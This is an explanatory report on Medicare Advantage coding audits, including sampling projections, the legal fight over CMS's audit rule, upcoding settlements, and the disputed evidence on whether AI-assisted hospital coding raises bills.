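A second coder sees a record only if the first decides it doesn't support the diagnosis, so nobody corrects a first coder who wrongly accepts one. The reviewers' mistakes are therefore more likely to favor the insurer. But the audit can't earn the insurer extra money. A supported but unreported diagnosis that the coders find can offset an overpayment only if it belongs to the same family of conditions as one under audit.

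Crowell & Moring's *CMS Doubles Down On RADV Audit Changes* describes a January 2026 memo in which CMS said it still intended to acquire AI technology to support its coders. Certified human coders would make any decision that could lead to an overpayment finding. CMS would still face the same design problem as hospitals. If the software marks a diagnosis as unsupported and both the first and second coders see that before reading the record, the second review is much less independent than it looks.

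### How the inspector general audits a diagnosis

HHS OIG auditors usually start by searching insurers' data for diagnoses that are likely to be wrong, such as an acute stroke that appears in a physician's data but not in any hospital's. They then sample members with these diagnoses and request their records. Most of these audits cover several high-risk diagnoses within one contract.

A contractor's senior coders reviewed the records for HHS OIG's 2026 stroke audit. If the first coder found no support for a code, a second reviewed the same record, and if the two disagreed, the coding supervisor decided. Any of them could consult a physician. HHS OIG says it used data mining to find the suspicious codes but doesn't mention AI in the record review.

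Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*, reports that two recent HHS OIG contract audits found almost $180 million in combined overpayments over two years at HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin. The auditors reviewed samples of records and projected the total from the results.

### What a projection does to the bill

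Suppose auditors sample 200 members from a group of 10,000. The average overpayment in the sample is $500 per member, with a standard deviation of $1,400. The standard deviation is larger than the average because most members have no overpayment and a few have a large one. The best single estimate for the whole group, called the point estimate, is

10,000 × $500 = $5 million.

A different random sample would have given a different average. The standard error, which measures how much the average would typically vary between samples, is

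($1,400 ÷ √200) × √(9,800 ÷ 10,000) ≈ $98.

The second factor is a small correction for having already checked 200 of the 10,000 members. For a 90 percent confidence interval with a sample of this size, the multiplier is about 1.65, so the lower limit is

10,000 × ($500 − 1.65 × $98) ≈ $3.4 million.

| Basis for repayment | Amount | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled members only | $100,000 | CMS, for now |
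| Lower 90 percent limit | About $3.4 million | HHS OIG, usually, when it recommends repayment after a contract audit |
| Point estimate | $5 million | CMS, if it collects projected amounts |

CMS's actual calculation multiplies the average fall in risk score by the payment rates of everyone in the group, but the principle is the same. CMS uses the point estimate only if the lower limit is above zero. Otherwise, it collects only the overpayments for the sampled members.

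The point estimate is accurate on average but will sometimes be too high, perhaps by a lot. The lower limit is too high only about one time in 20, but using it usually leaves the insurer with some of the overpayment. The choice matters most with small samples. If the sample had 35 members instead of 200, with the same average and spread, the point estimate would still be $5 million, but the lower limit would fall to about $1 million.

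Even a full projection would cover only the group CMS sampled from, which for 2024 payments means members its models rank as high-risk. If a contract has 60,000 members and 10,000 are in that group, the $5 million doesn't cover the other 50,000.

### May CMS collect the projected amount?

The law is unsettled, and CMS isn't currently collecting projected amounts. For 2024 payments, CMS plans to collect only the sampled members' overpayments when it issues results, but reserves the right to collect the projected amount later if the law allows. In the example, the sampled members' overpayments are $100,000 and the projected amount is $5 million.

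The dispute began with CMS's rule *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage* (2023), which allowed projection in audits of payments from 2018 onward. Humana sued, and a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule in September 2025. Milliman, an actuarial firm, interprets the decision as restoring CMS's 2012 audit standard.

The law firm Mintz (2025) notes that HHS OIG had already finished some audits of 2018 and 2019 payments using projection. Insurers that repaid projected amounts after those audits did so under a rule that no longer exists.

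The government appealed. A three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit heard the case on October 5, 2026 (Fink, Rice and Karagodsky, 2026, *What CMS Audit Rule Means For Medicare Advantage Plans*). Brewer reports that the judges seemed hesitant to accept that CMS had followed proper rulemaking steps (2026, *5th Circ. Hints CMS Medicare Advantage Rule May Violate APA*). The court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December.

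In November 2026, without waiting for the decision, CMS proposed a new rule that would restore projection for payments from 2018 onward. Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026) explains that the proposal would also let CMS project from smaller samples of subgroups. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. CMS expects the audit changes to bring in an average of about $9 billion per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026).

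CMS started auditing 2020 payments in March 2026, 2021 payments in May and 2024 payments in August. By late November, it had also started auditing 2023 payments. CMS's *Medicare Advantage (MA) Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) Audit Schedule* lists audits of 2022 payments starting in January 2027 and of 2025 payments starting that April.

Audit results take years. In March 2026, CMS published results for payments made in 2014 and 2015 (CMS, 2026). It had expected to begin issuing findings for 2018 payments in mid-2026, but now expects to begin at the end of the year. Those payments depend on visits in 2017, so a coder who accepted an unsupported code that year could learn of the error nine years later, if at all.

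### Why insurers object

The insurers' main objection concerns how CMS sets the payment for each diagnosis. CMS bases it on what patients with that diagnosis cost in traditional Medicare, where some codes are also unsupported, and those errors affect the payment for every diagnosis.

Suppose a disease adds $3,000 a year to a patient's costs, but 10 percent of the traditional Medicare patients with the code don't have the disease and cost nothing extra. The average patient with the code then costs $2,700 extra, so CMS pays insurers $2,700 for each member with the code. Suppose also that an insurer has 100 members with the code, 10 of whom don't have the disease. It receives $270,000, exactly enough to cover the extra costs of the 90 who do. If the insurer has to return the payments for the other 10 after an audit, it has $243,000 left to cover $270,000 in costs.

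CMS promised in 2012 to apply a correction, the fee-for-service adjuster, to its audits because they use a different documentation standard from the one behind the payment rates, according to an Avalere Health analysis (2022) published by an insurance industry group. CMS later proposed dropping the adjuster on the basis of its own study. According to WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025), insurers obtained the data and challenged the study, and CMS then abandoned the study and defended dropping the adjuster on purely legal grounds.

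That switch was central to Humana's case. Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS’s 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* quotes the judge's finding that insurers had relied on the old position and could face enormous unforeseen costs. But the decision was about procedure, so it doesn't settle whether an adjuster is necessary. The new proposal would again leave the adjuster out. Economists and health policy scholars filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal.

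The insurers' argument is logical, but it justifies payment for unsupported codes only up to traditional Medicare's error rate. Suppose 30 of the insurer's 100 codes were unsupported. It would have received $270,000 for members whose disease cost $210,000, so letting it keep all the money would leave it overpaid by $60,000. An audit without an adjuster would take back $81,000, which is $21,000 too much. The size of a fair adjustment therefore depends on error rates in traditional Medicare, which the parties dispute.

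An earlier HHS OIG audit, *Incorrect Acute Stroke Diagnosis Codes Submitted by Traditional Medicare Providers*, provides at least some evidence of such errors. It found that doctors and hospitals outside Medicare Advantage had submitted wrong stroke codes, which led to higher payments to insurers when the patients later joined Medicare Advantage plans.

Insurers also dispute the sampling. AIS Health's *Humana Disputes OIG’s Audit, Questions Use of Sampling* (2021) reports that Humana vigorously disputed an audit that projected nearly $200 million in net overpayments for a contract with about 485,000 members. A random sample can be a good basis for an estimate, but insurers have reason to worry about a small one, especially if CMS collects the point estimate.

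### The 2026 stroke audit

In May 2026, HHS OIG published an audit of acute stroke codes that physicians had reported without a matching hospital code in the same year. An acute stroke is an emergency that requires hospital treatment, so a missing hospital code is a strong warning sign that the physician's code is wrong. Unlike earlier audits, this one covered a single condition across many insurers.

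About 774,000 Medicare Advantage members had an acute stroke code for 2020, and 240,401 of the members within the audit's scope fit the suspicious pattern. Auditors sampled 100, of whom 97 turned out to be within the scope. The records didn't support a single one of the 97 codes:

| What the auditors found | Members |
|---|---|
| A past stroke, but no current one | 68 |
| No support for an acute stroke | 22 |
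| No record that the insurer could find | 4 |
| An illegible record | 1 |
| Weakness on one side from an old stroke, which has its own code | 1 |
| A record signed by a pharmacist, who isn't an eligible source | 1 |

The earlier highlighted-stroke example falls in the first row. Auditors estimated that CMS had overpaid insurers by $462 million for 2021, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $442 million to $477 million. The upper end equals the total CMS paid for the suspicious codes.

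HHS OIG calls the overpayments "potential" because its auditors looked only at the visits that produced the codes, and another record from the same year could have supported the diagnosis. That seems unlikely for many of these members, because none had an acute stroke code from a hospital that year. Mintz's *OIG Focuses on Prevention in New Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Report* (2026) also notes the audit's limitations but treats it as a sign of continued scrutiny.

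HHS OIG recommended that CMS stop these codes before they affect payment, for example with an automatic filter. HHS OIG didn't ask insurers to repay the $462 million, because the sample covered many insurers. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation, but pointed to its expanded audits and its new payment model. HHS OIG replied that 91 of the 95 stroke codes in the audit still count under that model.

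The insurers' own controls had not caught the codes, though some insurers may have introduced their controls later. Of the 63 insurers in the sample, 59 described measures to prevent incorrect stroke codes, such as training for doctors, but only 25 had procedures to find and correct codes they had already submitted. One insurer reviewed a sample of records every year but didn't specifically target strokes. Another deleted acute stroke codes that didn't appear in an inpatient hospital record, starting with visits in 2021.

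That rule requires no AI and would have stopped nearly all of the mistakes in the sample, but it would occasionally delete a correct code. In 34 earlier audits of individual insurers, records did not support 1,146 of 1,185 high-risk stroke codes. The other 39, about 3 percent, were correct. A coding tool could hold such codes until a coder finds a record of the acute stroke.

The audit also shows that old claims can be unreliable training data for coding software. Nearly a third of the members with an acute stroke code in 2020 fit a pattern in which that code is almost always wrong.

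### Why a 100 percent error rate doesn't describe all codes

The stroke result applies only to codes that fit the suspicious pattern. Those codes were more likely to be wrong, so the result can't be used to estimate the error rate among all acute stroke codes, let alone all diagnosis codes.

CMS's estimate for the whole program is far lower. According to KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity*, improper payments made up 5.7 percent of Medicare Advantage payments in 2026, or $23.9 billion. This is a share of dollars, not a share of codes or a measure of fraud. It includes payments with insufficient documentation as well as payments for diseases that patients didn't have. The figure for traditional Medicare was 7.3 percent, but it covers different kinds of payment mistakes, so the two figures can't be used to compare the accuracy of the programs' diagnosis codes.

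RADV results will need the same caution. If CMS finds that 30 percent of the payment categories in a sample are unsupported, that figure will describe members its models selected as likely to have errors. An insurer or software vendor can't compare it with the error rate in a random sample of coded charts.

### One-way chart review

After a chart review, an insurer can add supported codes until January 31 of the year after the payment year. In a one-way review, it adds those codes but does not remove existing codes that the same records show to be unsupported. Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage Under Continued Scrutiny* describes one-way review as a theory behind allegations against several insurers and medical groups.

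Suppose an insurer reviews 1,000 charts and finds 60 missing codes. The charts also show that 40 codes it already submitted are unsupported, and no other record supports them. If each code is worth $3,600, as in the earlier example, the two kinds of review have very different results:

| Review | Codes added | Codes removed | Change in payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | 60 | 0 | $216,000 more |
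| Two-way | 60 | 40 | $72,000 more |

Medicare shouldn't have paid the $144,000 difference. The 60 added codes can all be correct, so checking them would never reveal the overpayment.

A two-way review has to check the year's other records before removing a code, because another visit may support that code. Adding a code takes less work, since one good record is enough. Insurers therefore have a practical reason, as well as a financial one, to prefer one-way review.

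AI weakens the practical reason for not checking submitted codes. Software that already reads every note to find missing codes could also compare the submitted codes with all of the year's records and send the doubtful ones to a coder. An insurer that bought such a tool and turned off the check for unsupported codes would have trouble explaining why. That choice could also matter to the legal question of whether the insurer knew about the overpayments.

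In February 2026, HHS OIG issued its *Medicare Advantage Industry Segment-Specific Compliance Program Guidance*, which addresses AI-generated prompts, chart reviews and the deletion of unsupported codes. OIG describes the guidance as voluntary, so an insurer doesn't break the law just by organizing its reviews differently from what it recommends.

HHS OIG explains in the stroke audit that an insurer that identifies an incorrect diagnosis code must submit it for deletion, even after the final data deadline. Every submitted diagnosis must also be documented in the medical record as the result of a face-to-face visit, so an AI-generated prompt isn't enough by itself, even if it is accurate.

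### Settlements, by the step at fault

These five Medicare Advantage coding settlements involve different stages of review. The last column lists the government's allegations, which in most cases no court has tested.

| Organization | Amount | Stage | What allegedly went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente affiliates | $556 million | After the visit | Doctors added diagnoses that they hadn't dealt with at the visit |
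| The Villages Health | $541.5 million | After the visit | Codes lacked support or rested on changes that the treating provider hadn't made or approved |
| Aetna | $117.7 million | Chart review | The insurer added codes but didn't remove unsupported ones |
| Independent Health and DxID | Up to $98 million | After the visit | A vendor searched records and asked doctors to support more diagnoses |
| Complete Health | $14.1 million | Before the visit | Coders' suggested diagnoses went into patients' records |

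Kaiser's case is the best documented. The Justice Department's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes allegations that, from 2009 to 2018, Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it hadn't reported, then sent doctors queries urging them to add these to the notes from past visits, sometimes more than a year after the visit. Kaiser allegedly set targets for doctors and facilities, tied bonuses to meeting them, and ignored warnings from its own doctors and compliance auditors.

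The settlement includes no finding that Kaiser was liable. Two former employees who filed whistleblower suits will receive $95 million, about 17 percent of the total.

A careful coder could easily have missed the problem the government alleged, because once a doctor adds a diagnosis to a note, the note appears to support it. Showing the passage on the coder's screen wouldn't help unless the screen also showed that someone added it 14 months after the visit in response to a query. A coder needs to see both the date of the note and the date of each change to it.

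Mondaq's *Recent DOJ Settlements Highlight False Claims Act Scrutiny Of Medicare Advantage Providers* explains that the government considered some codes from The Villages Health, a Florida medical group, invalid because the treating providers had neither started nor approved the changes to the records behind them. The group itself reported the problem to the government and received credit for cooperating. Three insurers that had benefited from the codes also agreed to return related overpayments.

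The insurers had sometimes agreed to pay the medical group a set percentage of what Medicare paid them. Under such a contract, a code that raises the insurer's payment also raises the group's, so both have a reason to want it. The person choosing the code may work for the group while the insurer certifies the data, so each organization can assume that the other has checked the code.

Independent Health, an insurer in New York State, used its subsidiary DxID to find more diagnoses. In December 2024, the Justice Department announced a settlement over allegations that DxID searched records after visits and asked doctors for information that would support additional codes. Independent Health denied the allegations. A reviewer who works for a company that sells extra diagnoses has an incentive to find them, whether or not software does the first search.

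The Complete Health allegations involve a subtler problem. If a coder puts a suggested diagnosis in the record before the patient arrives, the doctor may leave it there without considering it. Another coder or an AI tool may later treat that entry as evidence that the doctor made the diagnosis. To prevent this, the software should keep suggestions separate from the clinical note and never use them as evidence for a code.

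Aetna's settlement is the clearest example of one-way review, which adds missing codes without removing unsupported ones. It is also the most relevant settlement for buyers of AI tools, because a tool built only to find missing codes would also leave unsupported codes in place.

AI doesn't appear to have been at fault in any of the five cases. Neither the Justice Department's account of Kaiser, which refers to searching past records, nor Mondaq's account of The Villages Health mentions AI. At Complete Health, coders made the suggestions. The Aetna and Independent Health allegations concern how the organizations used record reviews, and neither seems to have depended on what AI suggested.

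The size of a settlement depends partly on how many members and years the allegations cover and on whether the organization came forward, so it is a poor guide to how badly a review process worked. In August 2026, the same month as the Villages settlement, Monogram Health settled a much smaller case for $2.4 million. The government had accused Monogram, a home health company, of inflating diagnosis codes through its contracts with Cigna and Humana (Mukherjee, 2026, *Monogram Health to pay $2.4M to settle Medicare Advantage upcoding allegations*).

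## Has AI-assisted coding raised hospital bills without more care?

AI-assisted coding has probably raised some hospitals' bills without patients getting more care, but nobody has shown by how much. Insurers have found hospitals where a diagnosis became far more common on claims while use of its best-known treatment barely increased. But their published figures can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in coding, and hospitals were coding patients as sicker well before they had language models.

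### Why a correctly coded diagnosis can still fail

Much of the dispute concerns acute posthemorrhagic anemia, a shortage of red blood cells after sudden blood loss. Its code, D62, counts as an ordinary complication (CC). If a pneumonia patient has no other complication, adding D62 moves the stay from DRG 195 to DRG 194 and raises Medicare's payment by $1,198 at the 2026 rates given earlier. The same code can be worth more on a private insurer's claim. Private prices were about 240 percent of Medicare's in 2019, according to *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, 2024).

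Suppose a woman loses some blood in childbirth, and her doctor writes "acute blood loss anemia" and orders extra blood tests. The doctor's words match the code, and the tests probably satisfy the rule that an additional diagnosis must have affected the patient's care. Whether she actually had anemia is a separate question, called clinical validity, which depends on criteria such as how far her red blood cell count fell.

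As with the unconvincing chest X-ray mentioned earlier, the coder is allowed to judge only the documentation, not whether the patient met the clinical criteria. An insurer's auditor can reject the code on clinical grounds, so the hospital can lose the payment even if the coder made no mistake.

AI can make this more common by influencing the doctor before the coder is involved. If an AI scribe drafts "acute blood loss anemia" and the doctor signs the note, the coder sees a valid diagnosis from a provider.

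Diagnostic criteria vary. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, by a clinical documentation consultant, cites an obstetricians' definition of maternal hemorrhage as a loss of at least 1,000 mL of blood, or any loss with symptoms of low blood volume, and also a threshold of 500 mL for vaginal births. A woman who lost 700 mL in a vaginal birth and had no symptoms would meet only the 500 mL threshold. Doctors also differ on when to diagnose anemia.

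### What the insurers found

The most cited evidence comes from Blue Health Intelligence, the data analytics partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of 34 insurers. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (March 2026), Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues analyzed commercial hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. They counted an admission as complex if its DRG indicated a complication or comorbidity, and excluded DRGs without severity levels. They then separated the 10 percent of hospitals where the share of complex admissions grew fastest from the rest. For maternity admissions, they separated the hospitals where the share with an anemia code grew by more than 30 percent from the rest.

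| Share of admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, fastest-growing 10% of hospitals | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Complex, other hospitals | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Anemia code after childbirth, fast-growth hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion after childbirth, fast-growth hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anemia code after childbirth, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion after childbirth, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

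In the fast-growth hospitals, the transfusion rate rose by half, from 0.8 to 1.2 percent, although Wennberg and colleagues describe the transfusion rates as relatively flat. Anemia codes tripled over the same period, so there was about one extra transfusion for every 20 extra codes. The added cases were therefore much milder on average than the earlier ones, or some of them weren't anemia at all.

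These hospitals also started with about half as many anemia codes as the others. Roughly half of their increase closed that gap, and the rest put them above the other hospitals. The part that closed the gap could reflect better recording of a diagnosis they used to miss, although matching other hospitals doesn't prove that the codes are right.

The only evidence from medical charts comes from one Blue Cross insurer's audit of a hospital system with some of the fastest growth in the country. The system's share of maternity admissions with an anemia code rose from 2.9 percent in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. The insurer and an obstetrician reviewed cases and found that fewer than 20 percent met established clinical criteria.

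This is strong evidence of a problem at that system, but the published account doesn't give the number of cases audited or the insurer's criteria. If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 4.7 percent of the system's maternity patients had valid anemia codes, while hospitals without fast growth coded anemia in about 8 percent. Either this system's patients had less anemia than average or the insurer's criteria would reject many codes at ordinary hospitals too.

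### Where the billions come from

Wennberg and colleagues estimated the cost of the extra anemia codes at $22 million over the whole study period. A BCBSA web page, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, gives the same $22 million as the cost for one year.

They also compared total spending in 2024–25 with what insurers would have paid if the mix of complex and simpler admissions had stayed as it was in 2022–23. They attributed about a fifth of a 9 percent rise in inpatient costs per member to coding. The comparison removes the effect of price increases, but they describe no adjustment for sicker patients, so any real increase in illness would be counted as an effect of coding.

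The larger figure, $2.3 billion, appears in a Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*. It combines about $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending that "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding. The release doesn't explain either calculation. More than 70 percent of the total is outpatient spending, which the study by Wennberg and colleagues doesn't cover. The BCBSA web page links only the inpatient part to AI tools and attributes the outpatient part to "more aggressive coding practices", which don't necessarily involve AI.

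In September 2026, BCBSA published a second analysis with a different estimate, $942 million in extra costs for its own companies between 2023 and 2025. Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI* reports that $653 million of this came from more than 55,000 additional complex cases, or about $11,800 each. At the hospitals with the fastest growth, more bowel operations counted as complex, yet intensive care use, transfusions, repeat operations and lengths of stay were similar or lower. Together, these measures are better evidence than transfusions alone, because serious complications would usually increase at least one of them.

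### Does the pattern point to AI?

The March study links the increase to AI mainly through timing and public announcements by vendors and hospitals. However, more than half of the increase in the fastest-growing hospitals came before 2024 and 2025, the years that Wennberg and colleagues associate with significant use of AI. This weakens the evidence from timing. The complex share in these hospitals had already reached 54.2 percent by the end of 2023, and it rose no faster afterward, at about 1.1 points a quarter compared with 1.2 before. Some hospitals adopted AI early, so it could still have contributed.

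Grouping hospitals by their growth also guarantees a gap between the groups. If the changes at individual hospitals followed a bell curve with an average of 5.1 points and a standard deviation of 4.5, the top 10 percent would average about 13 points and the rest about 4.2. This is almost exactly what the study found, so the gap doesn't show that anything unusual happened in the top group. AI could explain some of the variation, but so could new documentation staff, a new record system or chance at small hospitals.

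A better comparison would group hospitals by whether they used AI. Wennberg and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 45 percent of 43 nonprofit hospital organizations were testing or using autonomous coding. If that percentage held for all the hospitals in the study, at least 39 percent of the slower-growing ones would have been testing or using it too.

BCBSA says it also examined hospitals known to use AI, but it gives figures for only one. That hospital's complexity rating rose 6.7 percent after it announced its switch to AI, compared with 0.9 percent at other facilities in the same state. One hospital chosen from many is weak evidence, especially since BCBSA doesn't give the dates or name the tools.

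Vendors' own marketing may be the best reason to think that AI has helped raise hospital bills. Wennberg and colleagues list case studies from SmarterDx, which sells software that searches records before billing. The company credits its product with $5.3 million a year in new revenue at one health system and $11.3 million at another. If those figures are right, the software raises hospital bills, but the added codes may or may not be valid. Vendors argue that their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

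BCBSA also has an interest in the result, because its members pay these bills and would benefit if hospitals coded less or regulators cut payment rates. That doesn't justify dismissing the data, but it makes seeing the methods behind the $2.3 billion figure more important.

### The hospitals' reply

The strongest objection to the anemia analysis is that doctors often treat anemia without a transfusion. In HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), Shawn Stack, the association's director of perspectives and analysis, lists monitoring, iron and other medication as alternatives. Wennberg and colleagues used transfusions partly because claims data record them reliably. A patient who received only iron tablets would look untreated in their analysis.

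The RACmonitor article adds that requiring a transfusion would contradict the official coding guidelines, under which evaluation or extra monitoring can be enough. But its author, who works for a consulting company, concedes that some consultants have pushed the boundaries and that some hospitals may report this anemia too often. She wouldn't query a doctor about it if the only sign of extra care was a routine daily blood count.

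The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published in August, calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated and offers four main explanations:

- **Sicker patients.** The association cites an aging population, more chronic disease and a rise of about 5 percent in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. But the case-mix index is the average DRG weight of a hospital's patients, so it rises when hospitals code more complications, whether or not patients are sicker.
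- **Simpler care moving to outpatient settings.** This would leave a larger share of complex cases in hospital beds and could explain part of the general increase. It is an unlikely reason for anemia codes to triple among women giving birth, as is the aging population.
- **Changed coding guidelines.** New rules for office and emergency visits could affect outpatient bills, but those visit codes don't determine inpatient DRGs. National changes in diagnosis coding would also affect all hospitals, so they don't easily explain why some grew so much faster.
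- **Human validation.** The association says people check AI-assisted codes and hospitals run strong audit programs. It provides no data on how many wrong codes these checks catch, and coders can't reject a documented diagnosis for failing clinical criteria.

The association represents the hospitals that receive the payments and is lobbying to restrict insurers' power to reduce them. It also accuses insurers of hypocrisy for describing their members as sicker when collecting Medicare Advantage payments and healthier when hospitals bill them. The audits and settlements described earlier give that accusation some support, but it has no bearing on whether hospitals' codes are right.

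### What independent research adds

Independent studies show that the trend is older than current AI. Crespin and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, analyzed about 38 million hospital stays in five states from 2011 to 2019. Stays at the highest severity level rose 41 percent relative to population, while the average length of stay remained 4.9 days. The researchers predicted a rise of only 13 percent based on patients' age, health on admission, length of stay and other characteristics. Their upper limit for "upcoding" is the remaining two thirds of the increase, which was associated with $14.6 billion in payments in 2019.

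They count more accurate recording of illness as upcoding, so the $14.6 billion is not an estimate of fraud. They call the figure an upper limit because their model couldn't include details that appear only in medical charts.

Acute respiratory failure with low oxygen, the diagnosis from the invented pneumonia case, was part of this trend. It appeared on 9.0 percent of simple pneumonia stays in 2016 and 16.7 percent in 2019, an increase that didn't require language models, whatever its cause.

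A newer report, RAND's *Inpatient Hospital Upcoding in California* (2026), estimates that upcoding added as much as $554 million to payments for commercially insured inpatient stays in 2023, relative to 2018. The California Health Care Foundation paid for the work. The data end before 2024, so they provide a baseline for studying the latest tools but can't show their effect.

The evidence that AI changes billing is more direct for doctors' visits. Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026) cites a study in JAMA Network Open that linked adopting an AI scribe to additional billed services worth $3,044 per physician a year. Scribes draft notes, so the study doesn't measure what happens when coders review suggested codes. The increase could also reflect work that doctors previously left out of their bills.

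PHTI states flatly that providers' use of AI is increasing billing intensity. Its sources include accounts from insurers at its workshop and the BCBSA study itself, so the claim isn't independent confirmation. PHTI's executive director told Axios that good data for 2025 weren't yet available.

### A fixed rule at UCHealth

In November 2024, UCHealth, a Colorado hospital system, agreed to pay $23 million over its coding of emergency department visits. If the government's account is correct, this is the clearest case of automated hospital coding going wrong, though it involved no AI model. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* covers claims to Medicare and the military health program TRICARE from November 2017 to March 2021.

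Hospitals choose among five codes for an emergency visit, according to the resources it requires. UCHealth's billing system automatically assigned the highest one, CPT 99285, to certain visits if staff had checked the patient's vital signs more times than the number of hours the patient was there. The rule excluded visits shorter than 60 minutes. Someone with a sprained ankle who had three checks in two and a half hours could qualify for the same code as a patient in critical condition.

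According to Arnold & Porter's *Beware of Automated or AI Generated Billing Coding to Government Healthcare Programs* (2024), the complaint alleged that the rule violated the emergency physicians' coding guidelines that UCHealth had adopted.

According to the government, coders complained repeatedly about the rule and patients complained about their bills, but UCHealth responded only to individual patients and left the rule in place. Medicare also consistently identified UCHealth as a "High Outlier" for this code in its reports. On this account, the failure was in how managers handled the warnings. A better screen wouldn't have fixed that unless coders could also stop the rule or force someone to review it.

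Langford's *UCHealth to pay $23 million to settle federal lawsuit* reports that UCHealth denied the allegations and said it settled to avoid long and expensive litigation. The agreement contains no admission of liability. According to HHS-OIG's *University of Colorado Health d.b.a. UCHealth*, UCHealth refused to accept compliance oversight, so the inspector general reserved the right to exclude it from federal health programs.

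A language model could repeat a mistake on the same scale, but the mistake would be harder to challenge. UCHealth's coders could state the rule and explain why it was wrong. If a model has learned to suggest the highest code for patients with many vital-sign checks, coders may notice only that it seems to suggest that code too often. Someone would have to compare many cases to find the pattern.

### What hospitals risk in practice

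A hospital is more likely to lose money to an insurer's audit or payment cut than to a False Claims Act case. In an audit, the insurer reviews the record, rejects a secondary diagnosis and pays for the lower DRG. The hospital can appeal with evidence that the patient met the clinical criteria.

Downcoding means paying a claim at a lower level than the hospital or doctor billed. Some insurers now do this automatically, and the American Hospital Association complains that they often don't review the medical record first. PHTI describes algorithms that lower unusually high visit codes and others that compare doctors with peers who treat similar patients. These systems can underpay a correctly coded claim because its code is statistically unusual.

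Appealing a small payment cut can cost a hospital more than it would recover by winning, as when an insurer takes $60 off a visit and the appeal costs $100 in staff time. PHTI also warns that across-the-board cuts may hurt smaller and rural providers that never gained revenue from AI. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn such policies after opposition, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict AI-enabled downcoding.

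Contracts can also limit a hospital's options. According to the RACmonitor article, most network contracts let the insurer change its payment policies by giving notice, and a hospital that doesn't respond has accepted the change.

Medicare can find unusual billing by comparing hospitals, as it did with UCHealth. Crespin and colleagues note that the federal inspector general warned in 2021 that a growing share of stays were at the highest severity level, although length of stay had not increased. Both AI and ordinary documentation programs can produce that pattern. A hospital with fast growth in one diagnosis should therefore check a sample of charts against clinical criteria before an auditor does. Gale, an editor at HealthLeaders, advises hospitals to review AI-assisted codes as rigorously as manual ones and to tie severity to objective clinical indicators.

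### Data that could settle the dispute

Claims data alone can't distinguish better recording from unsupported coding. In an invented example, 120 of every 1,000 women giving birth meet the criteria for anemia, and a hospital's anemia codes triple after it buys an AI tool.

| Per 1,000 births | Before the tool | After, if recording improved | After, if unsupported coding grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia codes on claims | 40 | 120 | 120 |
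| Codes that meet the criteria | 36 | 110 | 40 |
| Codes that don't | 4 | 10 | 80 |
| Patients with anemia but no code | 84 | 10 | 80 |

An insurer would see 120 codes in both cases. To tell them apart, clinicians would have to review random charts from before and after the change, using criteria that hospitals and insurers had agreed on in advance. The reviewers shouldn't know which charts involved AI. The sample also has to include patients without the code, because the review would otherwise reveal wrong codes but not the missed diagnoses that the tool had corrected.

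To measure AI's effect, researchers would also need the date when each hospital turned on each tool, and for which departments. They could then calculate

effect of the tool = change at hospitals that adopted it − change at similar hospitals that hadn't yet.

The two groups should have had similar trends beforehand. Researchers should compare the share of valid codes as well as total payments, because a tool can raise payments by correcting real omissions.

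Reviewers could use software logs to trace where the extra codes came from. If doctors had diagnosed anemia before the software suggested it, and coders had been missing it, the tool probably improved recording. If most of the new diagnoses appeared only after doctors received a prompt, reviewers should check more closely whether patients met the criteria.

Data on how often coders override the software's suggestions would also help, but a low override rate could simply mean that doctors had accepted the software's wording before coders saw the record. The logs therefore need to include doctors' responses to prompts and drafts as well as coders' decisions.

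Some participants in PHTI's workshop suggested requiring hospitals to disclose when AI generates or supports a code. This would let insurers compare claims with and without AI, but the charts and override logs would remain with hospitals and their vendors.
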